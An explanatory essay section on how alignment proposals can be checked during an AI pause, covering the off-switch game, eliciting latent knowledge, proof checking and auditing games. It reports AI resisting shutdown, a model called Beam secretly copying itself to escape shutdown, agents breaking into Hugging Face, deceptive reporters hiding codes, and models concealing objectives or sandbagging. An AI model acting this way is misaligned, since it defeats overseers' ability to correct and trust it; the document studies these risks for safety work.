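Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' understanding. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier users had already helped them correct. In their preliminary analysis, about half of all faults appeared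 in two or more programs, and all the shared faults they had examined appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

Knight and Leveson suggested that testing, as well as the uneven difficulty of a problem's parts, might explain the shared faults. These faults were generally more obscure, so testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Checks on an alignment proposal might also remove the unusual flaws and leave the common ones.

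The experiment had limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience, the programs were short, and everyone worked on a single problem. *Shape of Code* attributes the high error rate to the use of students. Other researchers have since found correlated failures too, though to varying degrees. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a replication with AI coding agents, also found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

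Extra reviewers can still help. Knight and Leveson thought using more versions of a program might make up for the shared failures. They also pointed to hardware engineers, who look for ways several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. A review panel could apply the same idea by choosing people who disagree about the assumptions behind a proposal, because people who work in different places may still have learned the same mistakes.

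### When the test is wrong

Even a good reviewer will reach the wrong conclusion if the test results are misleading. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for measuring how well AI systems write code. Human developers screened the problems before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that AI models often failed, so the share in the whole set may be lower, but the faulty problems it found make up about 16% of all 500.

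Experts also missed errors in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Both sets had been in use for about a year and a half.

The faults that OpenAI found made models look less able than they were, and the auditors could start from the models' repeated failures. A faulty alignment test might instead make a dangerous system look safe. Developers would then have less reason to examine the test, because it gave the result they had hoped for.

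### How far the comparison goes

The cases from mathematics and cryptography are a biased sample. People remember Kempe's proof because it was wrong, and historians rarely write about proofs that mathematicians checked and found correct. A gap in a proof also doesn't always make the result false. Euclid relied on assumptions he never stated, but his proofs turned out to be essentially sound when David Hilbert supplied a complete set of axioms in 1899, more than two thousand years later. For both reasons, nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate from a list of famous errors.

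The same selection affects how long flaws seem to last. A flaw found in the first week rarely becomes famous, so the typical flaw looks more durable than it is. But the list also omits flaws that nobody has found yet, and some of those may be older than any listed here. The listed cases still show how long a flaw can last. Under Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040, 14 years after the plan's publication. The flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol lasted longer than that, and the flaw in OCB2 lasted about as long. Calendar time is a poor measure of effort, though, and a leading alignment proposal during a pause would probably attract much more scrutiny each year than either of those schemes did.

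SIKE can be counted as a success for checking, because critics broke it before it became a standard. SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour* reports that the attack didn't affect the four algorithms NIST had already chosen, because they rely on different mathematics. But SIKE was also the second candidate to be broken that year, several years into the contest. If NIST had needed to make a final decision on SIKE in early July, it would not have known about the attack.

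The evidence about peer review has a similar gap. Smith pointed out in 1997 that researchers had good evidence of its deficiencies but poor evidence of its benefits, because nobody had compared it with publishing papers without review. The experiments show that individual reviewers miss many errors, but they do not measure how many bad papers authors would submit without peer review.

How each flaw was exposed matters more for alignment than how long it lasted. The table compares the methods that exposed these flaws with those researchers could use before anyone builds a superintelligence.

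| Flaw | Time until exposure | What exposed it | Could researchers do this for a superintelligence in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof | 11 years | A counterexample | Yes, if the proposal makes a precise claim |
| Needham–Schroeder protocol | 17 years | Analysis of possible message exchanges | Only for parts that they can model accurately |
| OCB2 | 14 years | An attack, tested on reference code | Only on weaker AI |
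| SIKE | 11 years | An attack, run on the scheme itself | Only on weaker AI |
| Student programs | Found in the experiment | A million tests against a reference program | No, because they have no reference superintelligence |
| SWE-bench Verified | About a year and a half | An audit of problems that models often failed | Only after failures of weaker AI |

Attacks on ciphers are unusually safe to try. Castryck and Decru could run their code on SIKE as often as they liked, and a failed attempt would have harmed nobody. SIKE also could not detect an attack and change its behaviour in response, whereas an AI might. Heawood needed only Kempe's argument and a map to find the flaw, and critics of an alignment proposal could work in much the same way if its authors stated their claims exactly.

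## Checking by argument, counterexample and proof

Critics can examine an alignment proposal on paper if its claims are exact. They can question its assumptions, describe a situation in which it would fail, or demand a proof that a computer can check. None of this requires a superintelligence, so researchers could do it during a pause.

### The off-switch game

Critics have examined one well-known proposal in this way, which is to make AI systems uncertain about what people want. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design without this incentive. They modelled a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative,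 and it has three options:

- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, yielding U, or switches the robot off, yielding 0;
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. The robot therefore does better by 4 if it leaves its off switch alone.

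Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning cut the power at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from it and would have no reason to leave itself exposed to the cut.

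People make mistakes, so suppose that the human chooses wrongly with probability e, and that the robot assigns probability p, at least one half, to the action being good. With the same payoffs, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). The robot gains by waiting only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability it assigns to the action being bad. The table uses an error rate of 5%.

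| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

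σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that chance rises as U rises, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot has more reason to wait if it is very uncertain and the human's choices track U closely. In one example, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

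Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the human is only partly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must be uncertain. But that proof assumes the human and the robot share a prior, or starting beliefs, about what the human wants, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

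### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if programmers make a mistake in an AI's model of human preferences. In his example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with even odds. The human knows which value the risky action has. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the AI counts the −50 as +54.

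The faulty AI expects at least 2 from the risky action and only 1 from the safe one. The AI may learn from the human's objection which of the two cases it is in, but it rates the risky action higher in both. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the action is disastrous, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so people would do better not to switch the AI on.

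Carey then tried several repairs:

1. He added a shutdown instruction that the human can give before the harm occurs. The faulty AI ignores it, for the same reason that it ignores other objections.
2. He hard-coded the AI to obey the instruction. The human can now order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 if the AI works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.
3. He let the AI avoid the situation in which the human can shut it down. The faulty AI does so, and the average loss of 2.5 returns.
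4. He gave the AI a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it works properly, so it achieves nothing.
5. He compensated the AI for whatever it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button costs the AI something, but fails if the AI gains even slightly, for instance by putting the button's parts to another use.

The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* was correct, so a reviewer who checked every line of the proof would have found no mistake. But the theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is accurate, and Carey's faulty AI is certain about something false. According to *Human Control* (2023), four conditions together are enough for this kind of AI to shut down when it should: the AI can infer the human's values from its observations, it knows everything else the human has observed, it can carry out a shutdown, and the human never requests one needlessly.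 Developers would find it hard to guarantee any of these for a superintelligence.

Some researchers see a benefit in a machine that sometimes disobeys, because it can ignore people's mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the debate over whether this behaviour is desirable. Disobedience helps only if the machine is right about when people are mistaken, and people need an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine is wrong about this.

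### When the robot stops being uncertain

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the programmers make no coding error. His essay *updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is the true human goal but believes that people know. If people move to switch it off, it infers that it has been pursuing the wrong goal and that they will do better without it, so it should cooperate.

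But the AI can also study people until it knows the goal and then pursue the goal itself. Suppose it scores outcomes from 0 to 100. It expects 40 if it acts now on a compromise between the possible goals, 70 if it lets people switch it off and pursue the true goal themselves, and 95 if it learns the goal and then acts. It prefers being switched off to acting now, but it prefers staying on and learning to both. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

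Designers might try to prevent the AI from learning too much by making human behaviour uninformative, but the AI would then also learn nothing when people tried to switch it off. If it could never resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the remaining possibilities and behave like a machine with a fixed goal.

The objection would not matter if the AI were sure to arrive at the right goal, because people would not need to correct it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It could learn the colour by asking people, without ever reconsidering the paperclips. Yudkowsky writes in his essay that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for a prior that would lead an AI to the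 right goal. His argument is weaker for AI systems that cannot learn enough to become confident, so uncertainty might still make less capable systems easier to correct.

Critics found these problems much faster than cryptographers found the flaw in OCB2, which took 14 years. Carey's paper appeared ten months after *The Off-Switch Game*, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named errors in the robot's model, and other ways for it to learn the goal, as open issues. But the game has only a few moves, and its authors wrote down every assumption. Critics of a method for training real neural networks would have far more to examine.

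### A game of proposals and counterexamples

Paul Christiano's research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, uses this kind of criticism as a standard method. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu applied it to a problem they consider central to alignment. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would look good only because somebody had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with a camera.

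To predict the misleading video, the predictor must in some sense represent the trick. Christiano and colleagues want to train another component, called the reporter, to reveal this knowledge by answering questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- a direct translator, which converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms and answers truthfully;
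- a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer.

People can train the reporter only on questions they know how to answer. On those questions, people's beliefs are true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, the human simulator would score higher because it would copy those mistakes. The two reporters differ only when a trick is good enough to fool people. A method that produced a human simulator would be a pseudosolution because it would pass every test that people knew how to mark.

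In the center's routine, a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it might fail. The builder explains which reporter the method should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story is implausible or inconsistent. If that argument fails, the builder needs a new method. The table shows the early rounds.

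| Builder's method | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on questions people can answer confidently | A human simulator gives the same answers |
| Let a person run the vault and try to fool other people, and use that person's answers for training | A reporter that reasons perfectly with human concepts catches every trick a person could devise, but misses one based on unknown physics |
| Use AI assistants to expand human scientific knowledge first | Training a network may produce knowledge more cheaply than science does, so the predictor still knows things people don't |
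| Search for the model of the world that best helps people predict the video, and have them adopt it | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |

The breaker does not have to show that a counterexample is likely. In the center's test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues agree that real AI systems are much messier. They still reject any method that fails in this simple case, because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also think the worst case may be easier to solve, since researchers can work through simple examples without waiting for experiments.

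This rule lowers the false acceptance rate but also rejects some methods that would have worked. A method that survives may still lack the positive case that Wentworth would ask for. Christiano and colleagues consider a surviving method ready for practical tests, which is a weaker claim than saying it is ready for a superintelligence.

Critics also dispute the method's focus on failures that people can describe. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI's concepts might quickly become impossible for a reporter to interpret, perhaps because the AI had gained new abilities by some route other than ordinary training. Christiano replied that the argument was too vague to help, and asked what computation the AI would be performing. Another critic answered that describing the problem concretely might be the hardest part. If so, a proposal could still fail for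 a reason nobody could yet describe, even if it handled every counterexample anyone had written down.

### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to propose training methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that handled every counterexample published so far, with a deadline of 15 February 2022. The Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round and awarded $70,000. By the end, the Center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

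No entry solved the problem. The judges sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described a counterexample to each family. Four of these counterexamples show how the judges reasoned.

**Rewarding varied answers.** If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the video looks the same as when the diamond is safe. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different ones. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The judges replied that a bad reporter could also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

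**Rewarding useful answers.** Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if another AI could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

**Penalising sudden changes.** Some entrants wanted to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. A human simulator suddenly changes its answer at that point, although the theft has hardly changed. The judges pointed out that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely alter the stored text but would describe a very different world, so a truthful reporter's answer would also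 change suddenly.

**Starting with a simple predictor.** A truthful reporter may be the easiest kind to learn while the predictor is simple, and developers could then update it in small steps as the predictor improves. But the predictor might start forecasting in a completely different way. A human simulator for the new part might then be easier to learn than a translation of it.

The contest also gives a rough estimate of how well a fixed checklist works. The judges said they gave prizes to proposals that they thought handled all the listed counterexamples. If none of the proposals was a real solution, a review using only that list would have passed 32 of 197 flawed proposals, or about one in six. Critics who could invent new counterexamples did better. The estimate is rough because the judges admitted that their standards were slightly inconsistent and that many of their decisions were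 fuzzy.

The judges were surprised at how often entrants arrived at the same ideas, and most submissions explored approaches the center had already considered, so the open call brought in fewer independent ideas than entries. Some of the counterexamples it produced were new to the center, and future critics can apply them to any similar proposal.

### Whether checking is easier than inventing

The contest suggests that an expert can often reject an alignment proposal faster than anyone can invent a good one. Researchers disagree about whether experts can also recognise a good one. The question became important in 2022, when Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems should do much of this research while people checked the results. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of plan, arguing in his list of reasons to expect disaster that people cannot inspect a much smarter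 system's output and tell whether its consequences will be good.

Leike argued that if checking proposals were no easier than inventing them, people would be in trouble even if humans did all the research, because nobody could convince others that a good proposal was worth using. He thought the strong claim that people can tell good proposals from bad ones, or can at least avoid accepting any bad ones, was probably false, though it might hold for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance can check proposals more easily than they can produce them.

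Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that an evaluator would accept as good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction will also be right, because being right is a complicated extra condition. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2^200 possible documents look promising and 2^100 of them are correct, a randomly chosen promising document has one chance in 2^100 of being correct, and selecting harder for a promising appearance doesn't improve those odds.

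Christiano objected that the same argument would imply that human researchers' work is almost entirely persuasive and wrong, which he thought was only partly true. The argument also implies that evaluators' skill makes little difference until they are close to perfect, which he found implausible. He thought that fooling people is easier than doing good work if they read a proposal only briefly, but that good work soon becomes easier than fooling them when informed critics have a long time to point out holes.

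Wentworth explained the difference by saying that people can examine their own thinking, so they can trust the process that produced an idea as well as the idea itself. Good researchers can make some of that process visible to others. He expected that inventing a humanlike chain of reasoning would be easier for an AI than following one. He and Christiano agreed that this was a central disagreement between them and ended the discussion there.

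Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, also objected that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and pointed to the history of cryptography. Christiano replied that it is still easier to recognise a good cipher than to design one, and easier to recognise an attack than to discover one. Dai answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He roughly estimated that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what a good cipher looks like, and nobody has yet proved that it is secure.

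Christiano's case and the counting argument may both be right, because accepting a proposal is a different task from rejecting one. A critic who has found a counterexample can usually explain it in a page, and others can check it in an afternoon. Reviewers who accept a proposal have to conclude that no fatal counterexample exists, which can't be shown in a comparably short explanation. Christiano's case is strongest when honest people wrote the proposal and critics have years to study it. The counting argument is stronger if an AI has searched a huge number of documents for one that reviewers will like.

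Leike also pointed out that the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If reviewers reject a good proposal, researchers can use more computing power to produce others. If they accept a bad one, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. In the earlier illustration, 40 of 1,000 proposals work. A lenient review that passes all 40 but also 96 flawed ones gives 29% confidence in each proposal it passes. A strict review might pass only 4 of the 40 and 1 flawed one. It would reject nine tenths of the working proposals but be much safer to rely on, because it would give 80% confidence in each proposal it passes.

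Strict checking does have a drawback during a pause. Each rejection adds delay, and governments that see proposal after proposal fail may decide to resume capabilities work without one that has passed.

### What a proof checker can establish

A formal proof could give reviewers the positive evidence they need to accept a proposal. Researchers write the claim and every step of the argument in an exact language, and a program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. The checker can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive they are.

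A proof can also cover situations that nobody has tested. An AI that behaves well in a million tests may still misbehave in the next one. A proof that it behaves well in every situation of a certain kind rules this out, as long as the real situation is of that kind.

Proof checking would catch mistakes in deduction like the one in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. It would not have exposed Carey's problem. *The Off-Switch Game* has a valid theorem about a robot with accurate beliefs, and a proof checker cannot tell whether a real robot's beliefs are accurate. A proof supports a conclusion about a real AI only if three other things are true:

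- the specification, which is the formal statement of what the system must do, matches what people want;
- the model of the world includes everything that could affect the result;
- the system that developers run is the one that they proved things about.

Even a simple specification can be contentious. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on AI that lets people shut it down, and they still disagree about what such an AI should do. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and colleagues originally asked for a system that tolerates or assists shutdown, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair broken safety measures. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for a system that obeys a shutdown button, does not prevent anyone from pressing it or cause anyone to press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

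*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because an AI might reasonably encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. It also limits the requirements to specified circumstances. An AI that warned its operators and urged them to switch it off could satisfy this version while violating Thornley's. A proof checker could confirm either result but could not determine which specification people should have chosen.

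### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that nobody can prove an AI safe, even in principle, citing Rice's theorem from computer science. The theorem says that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. If alignment is such a property, no general method can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether it is aligned.

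But the theorem applies equally to whether a program adds two numbers correctly. Imagine a program that, before adding *a* and *b*, runs some other program for *a* steps. If the other program stops within those steps, the answer is wrong by one. Otherwise it is right. This program adds all numbers correctly only if the other program runs forever, and no general method can always determine that. Engineers can still build reliable calculators because they design a program they understand and don't need to judge every program anyone could write.

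A checker can also answer "don't know". Rice's theorem rules out a method that is always right and always gives an answer, but it allows one that never approves a bad program and sometimes fails to approve a good one. Reviewers can use such a method if rejecting a good proposal does less harm than accepting a bad one. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but checking every state of a large finite system could still take too long.

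In practice, developers do not write modern AI systems in a form that anyone can prove things about. One opponent of a pause, who had raised the objection from Rice's theorem, concluded that people must verify an AI as they design and build it. He thought it was hopeless to verify a huge neural network afterwards, or to solve alignment by thought alone. He compared this to expecting Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace, who worked on mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, to predict Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in modern processors.

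A respondent thought that modern chip designers and security researchers could have found those flaws on paper. Babbage and Lovelace had no chip to test, but they also knew none of the later theory of processor design. The comparison is therefore a warning about pausing before researchers understand how superintelligence might work, but it does not show that they must build a superintelligence to understand it. Even the opponent of a pause agreed that researchers should not build a full superhuman AI as an experiment.

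### Designs meant to be provable

Several researchers want to design AI systems from the start so that people can prove they are safe. Such a design has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In practice, the proof would usually put an upper bound on the probability of harm, because nobody can rule out every unfortunate coincidence.

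David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture is an ambitious example. People, helped by AI systems no smarter than humans, would write the model and the specification. They would then ask a contained superintelligence for a much smaller AI to control some activity, and for a proof that this controller meets the specification. If the proof failed or showed too high a chance of harm, the controller would never leave containment.

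The best argument for this approach is that reviewers would not have to judge whether a superintelligence's case for its own proposal was sound or only convincing, which is the judgement they are worst at making. The proof checker would test only the logic. The superintelligence would not need to be trustworthy, provided that containment held. Failing to find a proof would mean delay and lost usefulness, but it would not release a dangerous system. People would still have to make difficult judgements about the specification and the model, but they could do so before the superintelligence could influence them.

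One critic doubted that existing proof methods could handle a model of the world with so many possible states. Dalrymple agreed that they would not scale well, but argued that correct limits on probability are possible even for very large models, though they may be too loose to justify using a controller. He expects powerful AI to help search for better proofs. He thinks the hardest part is finding a formal language that can combine scientific models at different levels of detail, and he wants researchers to work on that first.

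Wei Dai asked how to specify that an AI must not use propaganda to make people effectively insane. That might first require settling what counts as a good argument, or what humans really value. Dalrymple answered that the superintelligence would argue only about whether a controller meets the specification, never about what people should want. The model would also include deep uncertainty about human behaviour, so a controller could most reliably limit its effects on people by leaving them alone. Dai did not see how a rule limiting those effects could allow the countless small effects of any useful action but forbid propaganda. Dalrymple also accepted that someone could misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language.

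The model of the world may also leave something out. In one counterexample from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI tampers with a vault's camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The people modelling the vault would leave this fact out, so they could obtain a valid proof that the camera was secure when it wasn't. To find such omissions, researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with how real hardware behaves, including under deliberate attack.

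## Checking by experiment while capabilities are held back

Researchers can also apply an alignment proposal to existing AI systems and see whether they behave as it predicts. During a pause, these systems should be too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a failed experiment does little harm. But the method must eventually work the first time it is used on a system that could cause one. The value of the experiments depends on how much changes between the weaker systems and that one.

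### The gap between testing and use

All engineers test in conditions that differ somewhat from real use. Car makers can trust crash tests because the cars they sell are almost exact copies of the ones they crashed. Satellites are harder to test. Engineers can put one in a vacuum chamber, but they can't remove gravity, and some faults appear only after years in space.

A participant in an online debate about the first critical try thought superintelligence would be worse than either. The participant imagined a satellite that runs very different software in test mode and launch mode, and that engineers may test only in test mode. A superintelligence could resemble this satellite if it can tell whether it has a real opportunity to take over. Researchers could stage a fake opportunity, known as a honeypot, but the participant doubted they could make one accurate enough.

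### Twenty-four changes

Yudkowsky put the problem into numbers in the same debate. Suppose that 24 things change between AI systems whose failures people can observe and systems whose failures kill the observers:

- 12 of the changes have milder versions earlier on, and researchers notice them;
- 6 have no earlier version, but researchers foresee them and create them on purpose in experiments;
- 6 come as a surprise.

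In Yudkowsky's story, researchers invent solutions and test them while failure is still survivable. When the six surprises arrive, two thirds of the solutions keep working, but a third fail and everyone dies.

The changes he has in mind include AIs becoming smarter than any individual human and then smarter than humanity, each generation of AI writing the next, and AIs gaining options they never had in training. He says a solution tested in advance might carry over if only one thing changed. He considers the story generous, because he doubts that even two thirds of the solutions would survive or that a real society would search so carefully. He also doubts that two more years of testing would save a company such as Anthropic.

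Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and other participants disputed what follows from them. One asked why so many changes would happen at once. If AI improves gradually, researchers might face most of them one at a time and fix whatever breaks before the next. The participant allowed one exception, that many AIs might decide at about the same time that a revolt had become worth joining.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to contain untrustworthy AI, objected that a difference between test and use is not a strong argument by itself, and that critics have to say which difference would break which method. He agreed that one difference is frightening, because an AI working against its developers may hide a problem until it can succeed, and they would see nothing until it was too late. He therefore wants to establish that AIs are not working against people before they become able to take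 over. Yudkowsky asked whether he expected the changes to break only one thing at a time. Shlegeris said no, but pointed out that machine learning does not normally produce many massive jumps at once.

Another participant asked why losing a third of the solutions should be fatal. If each solution is a separate monitor, and any one of them can raise the alarm in time, the remaining two thirds are enough. With six solutions that each independently have a two-thirds chance of surviving, the chance of success is (2/3)^6, or about 9%, if all six have to work, and 1 − (1/3)^6, or about 99.9%, if any one is enough. But independence matters as much here as it does for reviewers. If there is a 10% chance that some unforeseen change defeats all six monitors together, the chance of success cannot exceed 90%.

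To defend his conclusion, Yudkowsky would have to show that particular changes break particular methods, and that too many methods fail together for the rest to compensate. His critics would have to show that the surviving methods are enough, and that no single change, such as an AI learning to recognise tests, defeats them all. Experiments on weaker systems can provide some evidence about both positions, but it will always be indirect where the six surprises are concerned.

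### The objection that a pause starves research

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves, change it and look again. Belrose thought a pause would break this feedback loop by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she believed developers could already align fairly well.

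She used the years before 2020 to predict what a pause would be like. Until OpenAI launched GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view, this work achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. She gave the example of the research programme behind *The Off-Switch Game*, which she said most people now consider largely irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to bring another such period, in which plausible but false speculations would become orthodoxy because researchers could not refute them by experiment.

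One reader replied that the failure of the old theories does not show that the newer experimental work is succeeding. Training might teach an AI to play a nicer character without changing what it aims at. Critics also refuted some of the old theory without experiments, as Carey did with the off-switch result.

Some supporters of a pause want researchers to use it to look for alignment methods that would work on any future system, and think that work on the latest models distracts from this. An opponent compared their plan to trying to improve a Boeing 787's jet engines by studying only propeller planes from the Second World War. The opponent also considered a hypothetical in which each new generation of AI has a 25% chance of breaking a method. The chance that the method survives four generations without fresh tests would then be 0.75^4, or about 32%.

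Belrose's objection has weakened since 2023 because a freeze would now start from much more capable systems. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, but newer models misbehave in ways that researchers want to understand. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model called Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that a copy could complete the work, and it never disclosed this. According to the report, the result does not establish that Beam could do the same against real controls or would do so in deployment.

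Researchers under a freeze would therefore have plenty to study, including behaviour that nobody planted. But the objection still fully applies to anything that changes above the capability level where the freeze begins. *Pause For Thought*, a comparison of pause proposals, notes that alignment research benefits from having advanced models to experiment on. It says a "surgical pause" takes this into account better than a simple six-month pause.

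### What each form of pause allows

The three forms of pause leave researchers with different systems to test.

| Form of pause | Systems available for tests | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on large training runs | Existing systems, and versions of them with planted flaws | Every change between existing AI and superintelligence |
| Cap just below superintelligence | Any system under the cap | Every change above the cap |
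| Slow climb, as in Plan A | Each new generation, up to systems about as able as the best human minds | The last step to superintelligence |

A slow climb in capabilities would expose the most changes while failure was still survivable, and researchers could repair a method after each step. It is also the riskiest option, because nobody knows exactly where dangerous ability begins, and one of the steps could turn out to be the first critical try. A freeze avoids that risk while it lasts but postpones all the changes until it ends. Under a cap, the amount of testing would depend on where governments set the threshold.

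How a freeze ends also matters. Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals did not cover chip research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted all limits at once, developers could immediately train much stronger systems, and many of Yudkowsky's changes might happen at the same time. Lifting the limits gradually would reduce this danger, though she doubted governments would manage a careful schedule.

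### Planting flaws to measure a review

Researchers can plant flaws in AI models, much as medical journals planted errors in papers. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. If some of the models are harmless decoys, the exercise measures false alarms as well as missed flaws.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind, called an auditing game, for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of pleasing the automated scorer that rates answers during training, then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The auditing methods included breaking the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and having the model write the user's side of a conversation,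 where it might reveal what it had learned to hide. The game had no harmless decoys, so it could not measure how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

A later game included decoys, and the auditors did much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models, and the only model they had cleared was deceptive. They were then allowed to train the models for up to 80 more person-hours. This helped them find the deceptive model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

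Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every deceptive model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it hard to tell which models were deceptive. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to recover when an AI has been trained to hide them, as these models were, than when it hides them for reasons of its own.

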